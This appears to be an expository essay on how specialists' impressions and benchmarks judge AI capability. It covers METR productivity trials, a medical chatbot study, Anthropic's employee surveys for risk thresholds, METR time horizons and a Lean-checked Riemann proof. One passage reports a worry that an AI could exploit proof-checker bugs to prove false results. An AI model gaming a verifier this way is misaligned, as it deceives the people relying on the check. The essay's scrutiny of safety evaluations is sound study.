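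A programmer might have ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand. If AI halves the time for four and makes no difference to the other six, it saves her 20 hours out of 100. But if she leaves those four out of the trial, it will measure no saving. The real distortion was milder, because only a minority of programmers and jobs dropped out, but it also lowered the measured saving. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than its estimates, and that its data were very weak evidence of how much larger.

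Measuring time also became harder. Some programmers did another task while an AI agent worked, so they couldn't easily say how long either task had taken.

The 19% slowdown describes the tools of early 2025 and may not hold for those of late 2026. Still, the programmers' estimates differed from METR's measurements by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason not to treat a reported time saving as a measured one. The size of that gap today is unknown. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected both reported and measured figures from the same people on the same measure.

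### Working faster and getting more done

A specialist can be right that AI made her faster and still overstate how much value she gained. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data, which would have taken her much longer by hand but isn't very important to her project.

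Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the period that METR's first trial covers. Most respondents were not in that trial and did different work, so the two results can both be true, but the respondents' estimate is strikingly similar to the programmers' mistaken one.

METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could find public work by only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from random.

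Some of the problems AI causes fall on colleagues, so the person using it may not notice them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes records from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

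### Medical advice for the public

The programmers were at least judging a tool they used themselves, but a doctor who tries a chatbot and recommends it to patients is predicting how well it will work for them.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios about a person who falls ill at home and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered.

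The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when the researchers gave them the full stories. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The group without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations show two separate losses:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full story | Named one while talking to a participant |
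|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the first loss occurred because people left out relevant facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of these facts, and in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models, which included GPT-4o, also made mistakes. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

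Even when the model named a relevant condition, many participants didn't put it in their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of those were correct. The participants' final lists were 39% correct, so they chose among the suggestions barely better than chance.

A doctor trying out one of these models would probably have missed both problems. She knows which symptoms matter, so her first message would resemble the full story that the researchers gave the models. If the reply listed three conditions, she would recognize the right one and be impressed. Without meaning to, she would be testing the model together with her own training, which patients don't have when they describe their illness and choose among the suggestions.

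Her medical knowledge might not improve the result much in practice either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

More testing of the usual kind wouldn't have predicted the trial's results. The researchers picked questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while its users scored below 20% in the trial. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to the participants' results.

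The participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less fully. The models are also out of date, and newer ones may ask better questions before they answer. Finding out would take another trial with members of the public.

### Asking employees whether a model could replace a colleague

AI companies also rely on specialists' impressions for safety decisions. Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on testing, with its major models. Before it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. If it could, Anthropic had committed to explaining in detail how it would control the risks of a model that pursues its own goals.

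Anthropic could no longer use benchmarks to rule this out, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores the company had set as limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do the job, even with the improvements to its tools they expected soon.

According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) pointed out that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

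Following up only with the people who rate a model highly can lower the count of high ratings but not raise it. Some of the 11 who first answered "unlikely" may also have misunderstood the question.

METR's most serious complaint about the survey was about the answer choices. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. All 16 employees could have believed the model had a 40% chance of soon being able to replace a junior researcher, and the result would have looked the same. Employees also read in the survey's opening lines that Anthropic would use it to help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

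METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

Other critics doubted that employees could judge freely. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that Anthropic was marking its own homework and that there was a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure.

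The case for asking employees is that they use the model every day on work that no benchmark contains. Anthropic expects to depend more on expert judgement as its models become too capable for its tests to measure. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance", but didn't ask Anthropic to stop asking employees.

### What "four times as productive" means

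One of 18 Anthropic employees thought Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than without any AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times.

Anthropic argued that the fourfold productivity figure didn't mean AI progress had even doubled, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the figure has no clear meaning. It could mean that AI is as valuable as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings. It could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, which is a much weaker claim because employees wouldn't have done some of those tasks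 without it.

Redwood, an AI safety organisation, also sketches how faster employees affect progress. If L is how many times faster they work and computing power stays the same, research speeds up by about L^0.55. Redwood credits research with two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs with the rest, so

overall speed-up = (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

| Employees' speed | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
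| 1.55 times, Redwood's own estimate | 1.2 times |
| 4 times, the survey's average | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 40 times, roughly what Anthropic thought a doubling would take | 5.4 times |

The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, which would put the effect of a fourfold gain between 1.3 and 2.1 times. But the exponent alone can't explain how much Redwood and Anthropic disagree about what a doubling would take, unless they mean different things by productivity. Redwood still thinks careful surveys of well-informed employees are among the best evidence available, though it complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how it ran this one.

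Some sceptics use the result of METR's 2025 trial to discount whatever employees report. When wunan posted on LessWrong about an earlier system card, in which heavy users reported a median twofold gain, one reply cited the trial as a reason to doubt the figure. That reply applied a measurement of older tools to newer ones, so its conclusion is also partly an impression.

Counting employees' output instead of asking for their opinions brings different problems. In a July note, METR (2026) considers using the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce to estimate their gain from AI, and lists ways this could mislead. For instance, AI might write low-stakes code more than 20 times as fast, but that code might be worth only 5 to 20% as much as ordinary code. At 10%, a twentyfold increase in speed would only double the value produced per hour.

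Anthropic checked several employee claims from the first weeks that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. Each contribution was real, but it was smaller than people had thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims, so, as with the Opus 4.6 survey, the checks could only lower the estimate.

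### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine the question from inside the company. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent just over eleven weeks there with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also studied employee surveys, staffing, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

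METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times that rate or as high as 3 times.

The main published evidence for the doubling is benchmark scores, which employees' enthusiasm can't inflate. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into a single index, and METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

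Benchmarks can't show why progress sped up. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports that it is confident faster growth in computing power isn't the explanation. But there is no comparable version of Anthropic working without AI, and AI use wasn't randomly assigned, so identifying the cause is still partly a matter of judgement.

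If METR is right about both numbers, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, employees would have to work nearly four times as fast to produce that speedup. This makes the Mythos survey's figure look less absurd, but it doesn't prove the survey was right, since METR studied a later period and AI can speed up research in other ways.

Outsiders can't check how METR weighed the interviews against the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

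The size of the acceleration surprised some of the people best placed to predict it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up.

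*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

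## Judging a model when tests are saturated or experts cannot follow its work

Anthropic surveyed its employees about Claude Opus 4.6 because benchmarks could no longer settle the question. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, so a better model could answer only about seven more of the 198 questions correctly, and some of those may be badly written.

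When tests are saturated, testers need either harder tasks or expert opinion. METR had trouble with both when it used them in 2026.

### How METR measures long tasks

METR's best-known measure has no top score. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

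P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, P is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is 27 hours, the model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and at 25% of tasks that take 81 hours. So someone who hands over 27 hours of work can't count on getting it back finished. The 27 hours refers to the time a person would need, and the model may need far less.

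The first horizon METR published, in March 2025, was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, or less than fourfold growth per year.

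### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running short of them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model solves nearly every task in the set, curves with very different horizons fit the results almost equally well.

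In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. It concluded that it would have to build more hard tasks to set one.

Setting a human baseline for hard tasks takes a lot of skilled work, because people have to do the tasks first. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 20 tasks that take 27 hours, it would need 1,620 hours of work, or about 40 working weeks. Cotra notes that METR more often estimates the human time for its long tasks instead of measuring it. The human baseline is therefore weakest for the tasks that matter most in judging the newest models. The baseline is also of little use once models pass it, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

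Even the measured times are less certain than they look. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without that assumption. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between skilled people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

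The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense because if METR underestimates every human time by the same factor, it also underestimates every horizon by that factor, so the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler names one bias that could change the growth rate, but he couldn't test for it. If METR's fastest people did its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and real progress would be faster than the measured trend.

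Successive doublings of a model's time horizon may also not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long tasks take humans with how hard they are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

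Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to interpret a noisy figure. In January 2026, her median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after one strong result, she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her first guess, although the comparison is rough because the figure comes from a different set of tasks.

### Asking people again

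When its own tasks could no longer put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR went back to asking people. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September rested mainly on information from Anthropic. METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of an Anthropic team that tracks AI research. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. An outside tester that depends on a company's staff for evidence will miss some of the same things the company misses.

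Expert judgement caught a weakness in June that a score would have missed. On an open-ended research task, METR saw Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The same model had just solved software tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved before.

The November update included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

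The first result may be less damning than it sounds, because a count of zero useful designs doesn't distinguish hopeless designs from ones that narrowly missed the standard. It would be more informative alongside a count for designs by people, since organisations also turn down most of their own employees' ideas. METR's staff are about as well placed as anyone to judge a test of AI, and they had reason to want the models to succeed because they have an obvious use for good tests.

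Any answer key for the philosophical arguments has to come from people, as it does for the safety proposals in *TASTE*, and their disagreements limit the score a model can reach. Models still did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

### What Lean checked in the Riemann proof

On the day METR published its update, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No specialist could have checked it by reading, which would take nearly 14 years at 50 pages a day.

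As Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it, the primes look as if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being one, and the hypothesis limits how far the real count can stray from what that would predict. If N(x) is the number of primes up to x and E(x) is the predicted number, then for every x above about 2,700

|N(x) − E(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 25.

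There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the prediction can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. AI had proved a much weaker limit on the error in October.

Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, which accepts a proof only if its small core program, the kernel, accepts it. The kernel checks each step by fixed rules of logic, so a proof's length and its author's reputation do not affect the result.

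Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of such a proof, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The day after it, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

1. Is the formal statement really the Riemann hypothesis? Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
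2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to compare it with Alpöge's theorem. They matched exactly.
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean? Several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages all accepted it.

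The fourth question was serious. Aaronson pointed out that kernel bugs had previously allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such a bug to prove something false. He still bet on the proof, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models set off a short spike of bug discoveries in Lean and other proof checkers in 2026. People worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen one do so unless someone told it to. His answer was con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as nearly all of mathematics does. Con-leche was among the checkers that accepted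 Alpöge's proof.

The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' statement. Andrew Sutherland of MIT independently compiled the code. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also announced a proof of a broader version.

Only the first of the four questions needs a person's judgement, and it concerns one sentence: every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts had agreed on that sentence before anyone had a proof to defend, and nobody has to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic about the 17 million lines.

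### What Lean can't settle

Alpöge works for Anthropic. In his letter, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he writes that near the end Claude began to leave him "in awe". The specialist's amazement was most of the evidence in Fischer's case, but Alpöge's awe adds nothing to the case for the proof, because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on his reaction.

His amazement is relevant to how good Claude's ideas were, and he gives an example. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis that involves counting the points on a curve. He built a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at each of those points. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m points, and a larger m gives a tighter limit.

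Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the trick doesn't carry over directly to the primes. Claude suggested replacing the repetition with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. It proposed a chain of length √X for a sum over the numbers up to X, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected that line to astonish other mathematicians, but most people won't see why it is surprising because they have no idea how long such a chain ought to be.

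People must also judge whether the proof gives mathematicians insight. Torres reports that Terence Tao places it at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and rebuild the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. Alpöge's intuition is that the argument will become much shorter, perhaps very soon.

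Some of the proof's value doesn't depend on understanding it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". Those results now all hold without the "if". A Lean certificate is much less useful to a mathematician who wants to use the method on another problem.

The hardest of these questions is how much of the work the human did. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to try it, after which Claude far outpaced him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine contrasted his months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October papers, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge had also been a junior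 fellow at Harvard (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*), so his guidance was worth far more than most people's.

As with the gluon paper, someone could check who did what by reading the prompts and trying again with less help, but outsiders can't easily do this because Alpöge used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. For now, the main evidence is the account of one participant, who was amazed and who works for Anthropic. He does claim the opening idea for himself, which a writer who only wanted to advertise Claude could have left out.

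There is a million dollars at stake in the answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered that sum for a proof since 2000. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hadn't decided what to do, according to Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

### The 940-page manuscript

Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo wrote it without a formal version in Lean. At 940 pages, it is less than half a per cent as long as Alpöge's proof. Even so, checking it requires readers who know the field and have months to spend on it, whereas the community settled the correctness of Alpöge's proof in a day.

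Those readers can now use AI models to help them. Within hours, people using such models had reported problems in the draft, and Masullo himself describes it as far from ready. This kind of reading is much better at finding errors than at confirming that a proof is right. One real gap shows that the draft doesn't yet prove the theorem, though Masullo's approach may still work, because authors often repair such gaps. If a hundred readers find no gap, the proof is more likely to be right, but they may all have skimmed the same difficult page.

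### Which method suits which work

| Kind of work | Examples | Best evidence that it is good | What a specialist's opinion adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | A proof in Lean | The checker's result | Whether it answers the right question, and what people can learn from it |
| Experts can check it slowly | Masullo's draft, Schwartz's particle calculation | Several experts who work through it separately | Almost everything, including whether it is correct |
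| Its worth appears only later | A research direction, a design for a new test | What happens when somebody uses it | A forecast |

For work in the first row, experts' time is better spent checking whether the theorem stated is the one intended than judging whether the result looks right. A valid proof of the wrong theorem passes every other check, and a program can likewise pass all its tests and still do something its user never wanted.

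In the second row, the time an expert spent checking the work matters more than the expert's reputation. Schwartz wrote a textbook on his subject and still missed Claude's worst error on first reading. Moving parts of the work into the first row also helps. A physicist can't check a whole paper in Lean, but she can use a program to compare the paper's formula with known results in special cases, as the gluon team did.

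Work in the third row is the hardest to judge, because a specialist can read all of it, find no mistakes and still be wrong about its value. Reviewers in Si and colleagues' study rated AI research ideas above experts' ideas, but no longer did so once other people had carried the ideas out. A specialist who calls a research plan promising is making a prediction, so she should write down what she expects to happen, by when, and how likely she thinks it is. After 20 predictions, she will know something about her own judgement as well as the model's.

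### Whether success on checkable work carries over

People who follow AI closely disagree about whether models that do well on checkable tasks also do well on everything else. If so, a tester can mostly rely on the first row and ignore the third.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers on it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A plausible reason for the gap is that companies have made much of their recent progress in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is right. This method is hard to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody can tell for years whether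 the choice was right.

On the other side, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He adds that one could earlier have suspected AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. That is a fair point, because a problem chosen before the test is stronger evidence than one chosen afterward. In his commentary on METR's Anthropic study, Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up AI research further.

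Yudkowsky's argument is strictly about work that someone can test. He and Kapoor's group could agree about every result so far and still disagree about how much of AI research is testable. It is easy to test whether a model has been trained to reach a given score with less computing power, but harder to test a decision about which score is worth pursuing. Mythos 5 did badly at something similar to that kind of decision in June.

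The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks can also grow while models improve steadily at both. Suppose ability on checkable tasks doubles every 3.6 months and ability on open-ended tasks doubles every 7.2 months. After a year, the first has grown about tenfold and the second about threefold, so the ratio between them has roughly tripled even though both have grown quickly. Kinniment and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since models improved on the hard-to-score tasks but remained weaker there.

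The Riemann proof supports each camp in part. Lean could confirm the finished proof, but when Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts, no program could have checked whether the idea was a good one. Choosing that direction took the kind of judgement that models supposedly lack. But Claude was working in a field where it could test its ideas by trying to prove things, and an expert had already picked the place to look. A researcher who designs a new test of AI has neither advantage. So the proof is good evidence that training on checkable problems produces some judgement within mathematics, but weak evidence about judgement elsewhere.

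Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research trials regularly with newer models, which is the most direct way to find out whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work. A blind comparison with papers by people would make the trials more convincing. If agents' papers begin to pass at the human rate, the gap will have closed for at least one kind of open-ended work. If they still fail after the time horizon has grown another tenfold, it will be much harder to argue that the skill carries over by itself.
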